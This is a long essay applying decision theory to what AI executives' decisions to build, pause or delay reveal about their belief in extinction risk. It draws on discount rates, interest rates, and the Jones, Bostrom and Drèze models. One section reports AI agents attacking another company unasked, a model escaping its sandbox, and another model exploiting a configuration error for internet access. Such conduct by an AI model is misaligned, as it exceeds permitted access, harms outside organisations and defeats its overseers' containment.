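Expecting AI to transform the economy can also be a reason to save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over human work and each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore save partly to secure a bigger share. An executive who thought this way might save as steadily as someone who had never worried about AI, even with a high *d*.

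An observer could estimate the change in *d* by comparing an executive's saving before and after alarming news. If impatience stays the same and the total discount rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, *d* has risen by 3 points. But news that makes AI look more dangerous often makes it look more powerful too, which changes the income the executive expects, and saving may change for that reason as well.

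### Why economists usually assume a discount factor

Economists who study repeated choices have a related difficulty. They represent a person's concern for the future with a discount factor, the weight given to next year relative to this year. A total rate of 5 percent gives a discount factor of about 0.95. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person picks one of several options in each period, knowing that the choice will affect what they can do later. In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) recall earlier work by John Rust and by Magnac and Thesmar showing that choices in such a model do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions. For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, an economist can find utilities that explain the data perfectly.

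An executive turns down an offer worth 90 today to work on something that will pay off next year. Waiting is worth 95 if the discount factor is 0.95 and the payoff is 100, or if the discount factor is 0.5 and the payoff is 190, so the refusal is consistent with both. Researchers usually get around this by choosing a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, before they start.

A better method uses something that changes a choice's future value but not its present value, which econometricians call an exclusion restriction. For example, a textbook's expected resale price doesn't affect how useful the book is this term, so if students buy more textbooks when they expect to resell them for more, their response is evidence of how they value the future. Abbring and Daljord prove that, contrary to a common belief, one such restriction does not generally determine the discount factor. It narrows the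 possibilities to a finite number if values very close to 1 are excluded. In problems about when to stop doing something, it leaves only one possible value.

Economists' method for estimating impatience from choices is hard to apply to an executive deciding whether to build AI or stop. It requires choice probabilities for many situations, an assumed distribution for the unobserved influences on choice, and the assumption that people's expectations match the frequencies in the data. Nobody has data on how often human extinction follows from building AI. Economists can estimate impatience because they take beliefs as known, but an executive's belief is what the observer wants to find out. The estimated discount factor would in any case combine impatience with the chance of survival.

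Discount factors vary substantially from one kind of choice to another, according to research that Abbring and Daljord cite, so measuring an executive's impatience in some everyday matter and subtracting it from the total may not work. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant rate of impatience would have to be about 50 percent per minute to explain this.

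### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Financial markets combine the saving decisions of millions of people, and some economists have tried to read expectations about AI from them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise. Investors who expect to be much richer have less need to save. Investors who expect extinction have no future to save for. In both cases lenders demand a higher return. The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule:

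real interest rate = *r* + *d* + *g*/σ

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. If σ is 1, impatience is 1 percent and there is no risk of extinction, then growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which the three economists use as their benchmark for AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31 percent.

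A high interest rate would not show whether investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction. With *r* at 1 percent and σ = 1, a rate of 7 percent could mean that they expect 6 percent growth and no extinction, or 2 percent growth and a 4 percent yearly risk that everyone dies. The difference doesn't matter to Chow and colleagues, who want to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether investors are afraid.

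Low rates are more informative. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will. Under the Ramsey rule, if the 30-year rate is 2 percent and none of the three terms is negative, *d* is at most 2 percent a year. That still allows a chance of extinction as high as 45 percent over the 30 years.

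The method needs several assumptions:

- At least some traders look far ahead, and prices reflect what they know.
- Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. This fails if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep money as useful as ever. Fear of extinction would raise rates even then.
- Uncertainty about growth is not too large, because people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down.
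- The rates are long-term ones, since short-term rates depend heavily on central banks.

The 2023 paper's new evidence, from inflation-linked bonds and from forecasts for 89 countries, supports the link between expected growth and higher real rates. The paper relies on earlier research by others for the link between the risk of death and saving.

Competition for wealth could also raise rates even if no one feared extinction. In Maresca's baseline scenarios, it raises one-year rates to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it.

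Even a perfect reading of interest rates would describe investors in general, and AI executives may disagree with them. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why the growth that Silicon Valley expects had not yet shown up in interest rates. If the people who build AI expect something that most savers don't, we can learn little about them from interest rates.

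### Counting people who are not yet born

An executive who cares about future generations gives distant years more weight, and extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might come later. But Jones finds that this concern makes the executive tolerate less risk only if AI does nothing to extend life.

The yearly rate in his model is the discount rate minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. To give the future more weight, he lowers the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which makes the birth rate higher than the discount rate. In both cases, the potential benefit is a singularity.

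With risk aversion γ = 2, every year of life after a singularity is worth 7 units, so the total with AI is 7 divided by the yearly rate. The results are:

| Concern for the future | Effect of AI on death rates | Yearly rate without AI | Total without AI | Yearly rate with AI | Total with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 2% | 325 | 2% | 350 | 7.1% |
| Ordinary | Halved | 2% | 325 | 1.5% | 467 | 30.4% |
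| High | None | 0.55% | 1,234 | 0.55% | 1,273 | 3.1% |
| High | Halved | 0.55% | 1,234 | 0.05% | 14,000 | 91.2% |

When AI doesn't affect death rates, greater concern for the future lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. A singularity mostly brings forward gains that ordinary growth would have given later generations. The value of getting them sooner rises from 25 to 39 units, but the value extinction would destroy rises much more, from about 350 to nearly 1,300. As the yearly discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff. An executive with a rate near zero would build AI only if they thought extinction almost impossible.

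When AI halves the death rate, greater concern for the future raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Halving mortality lowers the yearly discount rate by half a percentage point. With less concern for the future, the rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future count for a third more. With greater concern, it falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future count for eleven times as much. The lives lost if humanity goes extinct are then few compared with the extra lives that success would bring.

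The 91 percent cutoff depends heavily on the yearly rate with AI being so close to zero. If the discount rate minus the birth rate were −0.3 percent instead of −0.45, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 72 percent, and at zero it would give 52 percent. Jones also recognises that a constant birth rate and a lower death rate make the population grow faster forever, which could be another weakness. He responds with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double it. The reversal still holds in this example, but with a much lower cutoff.

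A more serious problem for an observer is that the executive might think stopping would only delay the benefits. If the same singularity and longer lives would arrive safely 50 years later, the cutoff falls from 91 percent to about 22 percent. Bostrom recalls a similar point from his 2003 work on future generations, which showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

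People can also care about future generations without wanting as many of them as possible. An executive may want to leave a good world to whoever comes next, but see no loss if nobody comes next. An executive with this view would think extinction harms only the people alive at the time, so Jones's larger totals would be irrelevant to them.

### When impatience favours speed

For people who consider only those now alive, impatience makes the gamble less attractive if the alternative is never to build, because it reduces the value of extra centuries far more than the value of the next few decades. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years is worth a risk of death of up to 97 percent. Adding a 3 percent annual discount rate to both death rates lowers that cutoff to about 44 percent.

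The result can change when the choice is between launching now and waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom finds that impatience favours delay if superintelligence would only make life longer, but favours speed if it would also make life sufficiently better. His formula for the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best can be written as:

cutoff for launching now = [*m*₀ + *r* − (*m*₁ + *r*)/*q*] / (*m*₀ + *r* + *s*)

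Here *m*₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the death rate after it, *q* is how many times better a year of life becomes, and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If *q* is 1, the two *r*s in the numerator cancel, so impatience appears only in the denominator and more of it lowers the cutoff. If *q* is large, the subtracted term almost disappears, and more impatience raises the cutoff.

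With Bostrom's death rates and safety work that removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives:

| Impatience *r* | Life is no better | Life is twice as good | Life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 38.8% |

An impatient person cares less about living for centuries but also dislikes waiting for a better life. If an executive launches at once, an observer who knows only that the executive is impatient can't tell whether that impatience should tighten or loosen the bound on the executive's credence. The answer depends on how good the executive expects life to become.

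### Concern as a rule against imposing risk

In all these models, concern for humanity is an amount that a person weighs against other things. Some people instead follow a rule, such as never exposing others to a risk of death without their consent. Moral philosophers call such a rule a side constraint because it limits what someone may do in pursuit of any goal. Häggström's demand that most of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence is a side constraint.

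No severity ratio can represent a strict version of such a rule. Even with an *R* of 999,999, a person would build if the risk were below one in a million, but the rule forbids building at any risk above zero. Making *R* infinite doesn't help, because building would then be infinitely bad whether the risk was one in a billion or 99 percent, and the person would have no reason to prefer the safer project.

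The rule concerns what a person does as well as what happens. Suppose an executive can build with a 10 percent risk of extinction, and knows that a rival will otherwise build with a 20 percent risk. An executive who only wants to make extinction less likely will build, but one who obeys the rule will refuse, even though they consider extinction just as terrible.

Driving a car puts pedestrians at some risk, so a workable rule has to allow very small risks, perhaps up to one in a million. This limit resembles a risk cutoff, but it doesn't rise with the benefits. If AI promised to cure twice as many diseases, an executive who weighs costs and benefits would accept more risk, while one who follows the rule would not.

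If an observer knew that an executive obeyed this rule, they could infer from the decision to build that the executive's credence in extinction was below one in a million, which would be very strong support for the disbelief reading. But the decision is also evidence that the executive doesn't follow the rule or sees an exception to it. For instance, they may think they impose no new risk if a rival would impose the same one anyway.

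### What "they care about humanity" leaves open

Before a claim that executives care about humanity can yield a number, an observer must know whether they count people who are not yet born and how steeply they discount the future. The observer also needs to know how much longer and better they expect AI to make life, what they think would happen if they stopped, and whether they weigh risks to others or follow a rule against imposing them. Here are some of the possible answers, using the calculations above:

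| What the executive cares about and expects | Highest credence at which they would build |
|---|---|
| People now alive, no impatience, lives of 1,400 years | 97% |
| The same, with 3% impatience | 44% |
| Future generations too, with no change in death rates | 3.1% |
| Future generations too, with death rates halved only if they build now | 91% |
| The same, but the benefits would arrive safely 50 years later anyway | 22% |
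| A strict rule against imposing any risk of death | 0% |

Musk's upper figure of 20 percent for the annihilation of humanity is compatible with building in four of these six cases.

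## When the executive's choice changes the risk: races, pauses and safety spending

In Savage's theory, people choose what they will receive in each state, but their choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states, just as betting on a horse doesn't make it run faster. An AI executive may be able to change the probabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

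The simple table of building and stopping also left out the danger from rival companies. If those companies would carry on, an executive who stops still faces some risk, and the difference between that risk and the risk of building is what matters.

### Why the level of risk drops out

Let *p*₁ be the executive's credence in catastrophe if they build, and *p*₀ their credence if they stop. *S* is the gap in value between success and catastrophe. *B* is the private gain from building, such as profit, fame or influence, and for now the executive enjoys it whether or not a catastrophe follows. If a world without catastrophe counts as 0 and a world with one as −*S*, then:

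expected utility of building = *B* − *p*₁ × *S*

expected utility of stopping = −*p*₀ × *S*

Building is better when:

*B* > *S* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The executive compares the private gain with the expected loss from the extra risk. If *S* is 1,000 and *B* is 5, the executive builds when doing so adds less than 5/1,000, or half a percentage point, to the risk.

| Risk if the executive stops | Risk if the executive builds | Cost of the extra risk | Choice when *B* = 5 |
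|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 4 | Build |
| 60% | 60.4% | 4 | Build |
| 2% | 2.6% | 6 | Stop |
| 60% | 60.6% | 6 | Stop |
| 60% | 59% | −10 | Build |

An executive who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive and one who thinks it is probably doomed make the same choice if they think building raises the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. The earlier risk cutoff is the special case in which nobody else would build. Then *p*₀ is zero, all the risk comes from building, and this executive builds only if their credence in catastrophe is below 0.5 percent.

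If extinction would also wipe out the private gain, the starting level of risk has a small effect, because *B* is worth less to someone more likely to die before enjoying it. The largest acceptable increase in risk is about 0.49 percentage points for an executive who starts at 2 percent and 0.20 points for one who starts at 60 percent. No outsider could measure an executive's beliefs precisely enough to use that difference.

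In the last row of the table, the executive thinks their company makes catastrophe less likely, and would build even if *B* were zero. Amodei claims to be in this position. He writes that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, because rivals would copy its safety practices. He asks candidates who accept a job because of one of those practices to tell the companies they turned down.

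Amodei also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too, and that this is not worth it if the practices they copy are still inadequate. The two men disagree about whether *p*₁ − *p*₀ is negative or positive. Amodei's decision to build does not help settle this, and anyone who wants to build for other reasons would find it convenient to believe that their own company makes the world safer.

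### "Others will build it anyway"

AI executives increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about the United States in September 2026, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

How much an observer can learn from a decision to build depends on how far the executive accepts this argument. Let *f* be the share of the risk that would disappear if this one executive stopped. The increase in risk from building is then *f* × *p*₁, and the executive builds only if *p*₁ is below *B*/(*f* × *S*). With *S* at 1,000 and *B* at 5, the limits are:

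| Share of the risk that would disappear if the executive stopped | Highest credence at which they would build |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 0.5% or less | No limit |

A critic who takes the decision to build AI as a sign that the executive doesn't believe in the risk has to assume that *f* is large. A defender who says that others will build it anyway assumes that *f* is close to zero, so the defender can't also cite the decision as a sign that the executive considers AI safe.

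There is some evidence for a small *f*. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so if one stopped, its rivals would soon build what it would have built. But if a leading company speeds up the field, its departure would slow the others down. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, people at the labs underestimate *f*. But to infer an executive's credence, an observer needs the value of *f* that the executive believes, even if it is wrong.

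Rivals also reduce *B* for an executive who builds AI to benefit humanity. If another company would develop the same cures a few months later, this executive only makes them available those few months earlier. An executive therefore can't fully claim both that the world would lose AI's benefits without their work and that someone else would build the same thing.

The formula also explains how someone can refuse to stop alone and still urge everyone to slow down. Suppose, again with *S* at 1,000, that an executive would lose 5 by pausing alone and would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The reduction is worth only 2, so the executive carries on. In a joint pause, the same executive might lose only 3, because rivals would not overtake them, and the risk might fall by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50.

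### Drèze's theory

Drèze, who published Aumann's letter about the sick wife, thought that influence over events could solve the problem it raised. He began working on the idea in his 1958 doctoral dissertation and published the complete model in 1987. The model builds on what insurers call moral hazard: a homeowner with generous fire insurance has less reason to be careful, because a fire would cost them less. The drop in their care is some evidence of how much they would value the insurance money after a fire.

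In a 2018 paper, Drèze illustrates the method with a sailor who plans to cross the Atlantic as a storm builds. The storm might do minor damage to his boat or bring down its mast. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, which would make losing the mast less likely.

Suppose the storm is certain to cross his route. If he sails alone, he thinks minor damage and a lost mast are equally likely. A dollar is worth three times as much to him if he loses the mast, because he'll have a large repair to pay for. He is therefore indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if he loses the mast and one that pays $300 if he has only minor damage. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him in both cases would infer that he put the chance of losing the mast at 75 percent.

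The observer could instead see how prizes affect the trouble he would take to find a crew. If he will receive $100 whatever happens, losing the mast becomes a little less bad compared with minor damage, so he would take a little less trouble. If he will receive $100 for a lost mast and $300 for minor damage, he would take as much trouble as he would without prizes. This shows that the two prizes are worth the same to him, so since he is indifferent between the two bets, he must consider the two outcomes equally likely.

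The same reasoning defeats the rescaling that made an executive with a 25 percent credence in catastrophe look like one with a 1 percent credence. That rescaling multiplied every utility in the catastrophe state by 25 and those in the other state by about 0.758. Suppose a safety programme would lower the executive's credence in catastrophe from 25 to 20 percent. To preserve the products of probability and utility, an executive with the rescaled utilities would need a credence of 0.8 percent (20/25) in catastrophe and about 106 percent (80/0.758) in no catastrophe. No credence can exceed 100 percent, so an observer who knew the executive's choices both with and without the programme could reject the rescaling.

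Drèze's result depends on two main conditions. First, the person's preferences within each state must not depend on which action they took. Second, their actions must supply as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that no set can be made by adding multiples of the others. With two states, one action that changes the risk is enough. With more states, the person needs more kinds of influence, although news can sometimes take their place. The sailor can't affect the storm's path, but he can wait for tomorrow's forecast, and the weather office publishes the probabilities. Dreze and Rustichini (2000) explain in *State-dependent utility and decision theory* that if the second condition fails, choices narrow down the probabilities but don't determine them exactly. Drèze concedes that a version of this condition is "unlikely to be verified in many (most!) situations".

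A person's choices may not reveal both their beliefs and their goals even if they can influence every state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives a counterexample that also works with AI risks. Suppose an executive thinks that loss of control over AI and catastrophic misuse by people are equally likely, at 10 percent each, and that every available safety measure would reduce both by the same amount. An observer couldn't distinguish this executive's choices from those of a second executive who puts loss of control at 5 percent and misuse at 15 percent, and who values prizes twice as much as the first does after a loss of control and two thirds as much after misuse.

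### Testing the conditions on an AI company

Drèze's method fails for human extinction because it needs prizes that matter to the person in every state. Suppose no prize has any value after extinction. If we count extinction as 0, an executive's expected utility is simply the probability of survival multiplied by the value of the surviving world, less the cost of any safety measures. An observer can halve the probability of survival and double the value of everything in the surviving world without changing a single choice. These three executives, for example, would pay exactly the same for a safety programme:

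| Credence in extinction without the programme | Credence with the programme | Value of survival, *S* | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 60% | 6 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 20% | 3 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 4% | 2.5 | 0.15 |

Drèze's theory could still help with a catastrophe that left survivors who cared about money. But the observer would have to see how the executive's safety decisions changed as the prizes for each outcome varied, and nobody runs that experiment on AI executives.

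An executive's preferences within a state may also depend on what they did. Many people would find a catastrophe worse if their own company had caused it, or enjoy a success more if they had brought it about. *Expected Utility in 3D* treats this dependence on the act as a source of ambiguity in addition to state-dependent utility. If an executive would feel extra guilt about a disaster their company caused, their expected guilt depends on how likely the company is to cause one. An observer who ignored this could mistake a strong sense of responsibility for a high estimate of the risk.

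Baccelli's more philosophical objection is that even if all the technical conditions held, the method would have "essentially traded one identification problem for another". The method recovers what a person believes will happen given each action they might take, and those beliefs include their opinion of their own influence. An executive might put the risk at 20 percent if their company builds and 25 percent if it doesn't. A government that wants to know how dangerous AI is would have to separate the executive's view of the technology from their confidence in their own company.

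### What a pause or a safety budget shows

In everyday life, spending on safety reveals something about values. If someone pays $100 for a device that cuts their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they must value their life at $10 million or more, assuming they buy it only for safety. Economists can make this inference when accident statistics show how much the device helps. No such statistics exist for an AI company's safety budget, so an observer doesn't know how much the executive thinks the money reduces the risk.

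The same goes for a pause. Let *K* be its cost to the executive, including lost revenue and a smaller lead, and let *D* be the reduction in risk that the executive expects from it. If the pause has no other benefits, choosing it shows that:

*D* × *S* ≥ *K*

A pause can also have legal, commercial or security benefits. If these are worth *M*, the pause shows only that *D* × *S* is at least *K* − *M*. Suppose that a pause costs 5 and that the executive expects it to remove a tenth of the risk. The smallest value of *S* that would justify the pause is then:

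| Credence in catastrophe before the pause | No other benefits | Other benefits worth 4 | Other benefits worth 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 1,000 | Any *S* |
| 10% | 500 | 100 | Any *S* |
| 25% | 200 | 40 | Any *S* |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | Any *S* |

A costly pause therefore rules out anyone with both a low credence and a low *S*. It can also set a minimum for the credence, because no pause can remove more risk than there is. If an observer knew that *S* was at most 1,000 and that the pause had a net cost of 5, the executive's credence would have to be at least 0.5 percent. If the pause's other benefits cover its cost, it rules out nobody, not even someone certain that AI will never cause extinction.

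### The dropped pledge and the summer pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even if its rivals did not. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists the change among events showing the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct.

The company's leaders could have dropped the pledge without becoming less worried. A promise to pause alone is worth keeping only if *D* × *S* exceeds *K* when the time comes, and *D* depends on the competition. With *S* at 1,000 and *K* at 5, a pause has to reduce the risk by more than half a percentage point. It might reduce the risk by one point if rivals are a year behind, but by only 0.2 points if they are three months behind. An executive whose lead shrank from a year to three months would then drop the pledge without changing their mind about the danger or about what matters.

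Dropping the pledge is evidence against some combinations of beliefs and goals, such as an *S* of 1,000 and a belief that a solo pause would reduce the risk by five points at a cost of 5. But someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent could still have dropped it if they thought a pause by one company would barely reduce the risk.

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of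 AI agents look for weaknesses in its defences. It resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic also had incidents. It said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

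Any company whose software breaks into other people's computers has good reason to stop and fix it. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the possible legal and commercial costs of carrying on were large. Avoiding those costs may well have been worth more than the pauses cost, in which case the pauses are consistent with any combination of belief and value. OpenAI restarted training once it had repaired its defences. An executive worried only about security would do the same, though one worried about extinction would also want those repairs. A pause that continued long after the repairs would be harder to explain by security alone.

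### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Coxon's resignation in September had a clearer private cost. Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, but his resignation post attacked both companies, so it hardly helped that investment.

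Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he cared about something more than the shares, but it doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was. One researcher's departure barely slows a large company. If he expected his resignation to reduce the risk by one in a million, and he valued the shares at 1 unit, he would need an *S* of at least a million to justify leaving on those grounds. He may have expected a larger effect from publicity, and his post did spread widely. Or he may have refused to take part without expecting to change the outcome.

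Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon's warning, stayed at Anthropic. The Next Web attributes the difference to whether each man accepted the argument that stopping lets whoever is least worried lead AI development. Their jobs could also explain it. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, while Hubinger leads research on making models safe. Coxon could think that his work increased the risk, and Hubinger that his reduced it. They might still agree completely about how likely extinction is and how bad it would be.

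### Amodei's essays and the November delay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned. It has three steps, but the only one Amodei committed Anthropic to without waiting for others was giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. Limits on the pace of progress would need cooperation from the rest of the industry, and eventually from other countries. He wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead.

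If he is right about that, *K* is close to zero for a joint slowdown, and even a small concern about catastrophe would be enough to support one. *K* might be negative for a company near the front, since a slowdown could help it keep its place. Calling for a slowdown sacrifices even less if the government is likely to refuse. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump did refuse, and that readers' views of the essay ranged from dismissing it as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock-market listing to thinking its proposal went nowhere near far enough. Refusing to join an effective slowdown with a small *K* would have been more revealing, because it would have shown that *D* × *S* was very small.

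Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, so that no rival could pull ahead. In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include AI's benefits, his belief that people can build it safely, and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. A pause that included everyone would address that danger, so it is unclear how strongly he would still object.

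The essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei announced that this time the company had chosen on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is half the lead if the leading companies are three months apart.

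Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons to doubt the cost of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. New products kept arriving, and the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The post acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The prospectus is better evidence of a real cost than the essay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

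Even so, *K* − *M* could be positive or negative. Preventing theft of the weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and better alignment makes a better product. If the delay did have a net cost, that counts against the view that Amodei thinks the danger is negligible and cares only moderately about avoiding it. He could still have a credence of 25 percent and a moderate *S*, or a credence of 1 percent and a very large *S*.

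Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. That period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security work are exempt, so Anthropic probably gives up little at first.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published a statement saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches complains that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. The statement also expresses values rather than probabilities. Anyone with a severity ratio above zero would prefer stopping to losing control, however likely they thought losing control was.

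## Whether ordinary assumptions about people close the gap

People often infer beliefs from conduct, and they are usually right. Anyone watching a woman inspect an old footbridge will conclude that she thinks it is safe if she crosses it, and unsafe if she takes the long way round. A critic of the AI companies can therefore object that decision theorists set an absurdly high standard for inferring beliefs. On this view, executives who build AI surely think it is safe, because they are exposing themselves and everyone else to its risks.

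### Why the inference works for a bridge

The person watching the walker assumes that she values staying alive far more than saving ten minutes, an assumption so ordinary that it goes unnoticed. Suppose the ten minutes are worth $5 to her and her life is worth $10 million, the typical American figure that Jones uses. Her severity ratio *R* is then 2 million, and by the formula 1/(1 + *R*) she crosses only if she puts the chance of a fatal collapse below about one in two million.

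If the observer is wrong about her values by up to a factor of ten in either direction, her cutoff lies between one in 200,000 and one in 20 million. Anyone who crosses with a cutoff in that range thinks the bridge is very safe. Everyday inference works here because the observer wants only a rough answer, and every plausible value of *R* gives the same one. A refusal to cross is weaker evidence than people tend to suppose, because it shows only that she puts the chance of collapse above a tiny cutoff. She may still think the bridge will almost certainly hold.

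The observer can also check other explanations, such as that she is afraid of heights or wants the exercise. If she crosses three other high bridges on the same walk, both become unlikely, because her values presumably stay the same from one bridge to the next. Observers can't make the same comparison for an AI executive, because no executive has a record of accepting or refusing other gambles with human extinction.

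Now suppose a forest fire is coming up behind her, and she thinks she has an even chance of dying if she stays where she is. She will cross as long as she puts the chance of a fatal collapse below 50 percent, so we can infer very little from her crossing about how safe she thinks the bridge is. In Bostrom's comparison of AI to a dangerous operation, not going ahead carries a similar danger, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. Amodei's fear of authoritarian powers is another example. The inference depends on whether the executive believes there is such a danger, even if critics think that stopping is safe.

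### Charity towards beliefs and desires

Philosophers have tried to spell out the assumptions behind everyday interpretation. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out both what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he relied on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes, wherever plausible, that the speaker is right by the interpreter's own standards.

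David Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation" extends the principle of charity to desires. Its interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Two of Lewis's principles are that the interpreter should find beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational, and should credit him with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led.

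Assuming that the executive is rational doesn't settle the executive's credence, because a credence of 25 percent with *R* = 2 and a credence of 1 percent with *R* = 66 both make building rational. Interpreters can use the principle of charity to choose between them, but equally charitable interpreters will choose differently depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is above 10 percent will expect a well-informed executive to agree too, and will look for goals that explain the building. Someone who considers the danger negligible will expect a well-informed executive to share that view, and will explain the building by the executive's disbelief in the danger. This difficulty hardly arises with footbridges, because walkers and onlookers hold much the same views about them.

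Davidson had worked on the decision theorists' problem himself. In 1956 he and Patrick Suppes published a version of Ramsey's method, and Baccelli makes the same objection to their version as to Ramsey's.

### Two observers with different assumptions

An observer who doesn't know an executive's values can still assign probabilities to them. A Bayesian observer starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every combination of credence and severity ratio, and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing what the executive does.

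One such observer might be sure that *R* lies between 1 and 10, so the decision to build puts an upper bound on the executive's credence of between 50 and 9 percent. A second might be sure that *R* lies between 100 and 1,000, which gives a bound of between 1 and 0.1 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that each observer considers only the two ends of their range, thinks them equally likely, and initially treats every value of the executive's credence from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable.

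| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of *R* | 1 or 10 | 100 or 1,000 |
| Average estimate of the executive's credence at first | 50% | 50% |
| The same after one decision to build | 22% | 0.45% |
| The same after 100 decisions to build | 22% | 0.45% |
| Probability of the lower *R* at first | 50% | 50% |
| The same after any number of decisions to build | 85% | 91% |

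The first decision to build rules out every combination in which the credence is above the cutoff, so both observers lower their estimate of the credence. More combinations remain with a low *R* than with a high one, so they also conclude that the executive probably minds extinction less than they had thought. How far they move towards each reading depends on the prior.

Later decisions of the same kind add no information, because every combination of beliefs and goals that fits the first decision also predicts the later ones. Bayesians with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but only if the hypotheses they disagree about predict different evidence.

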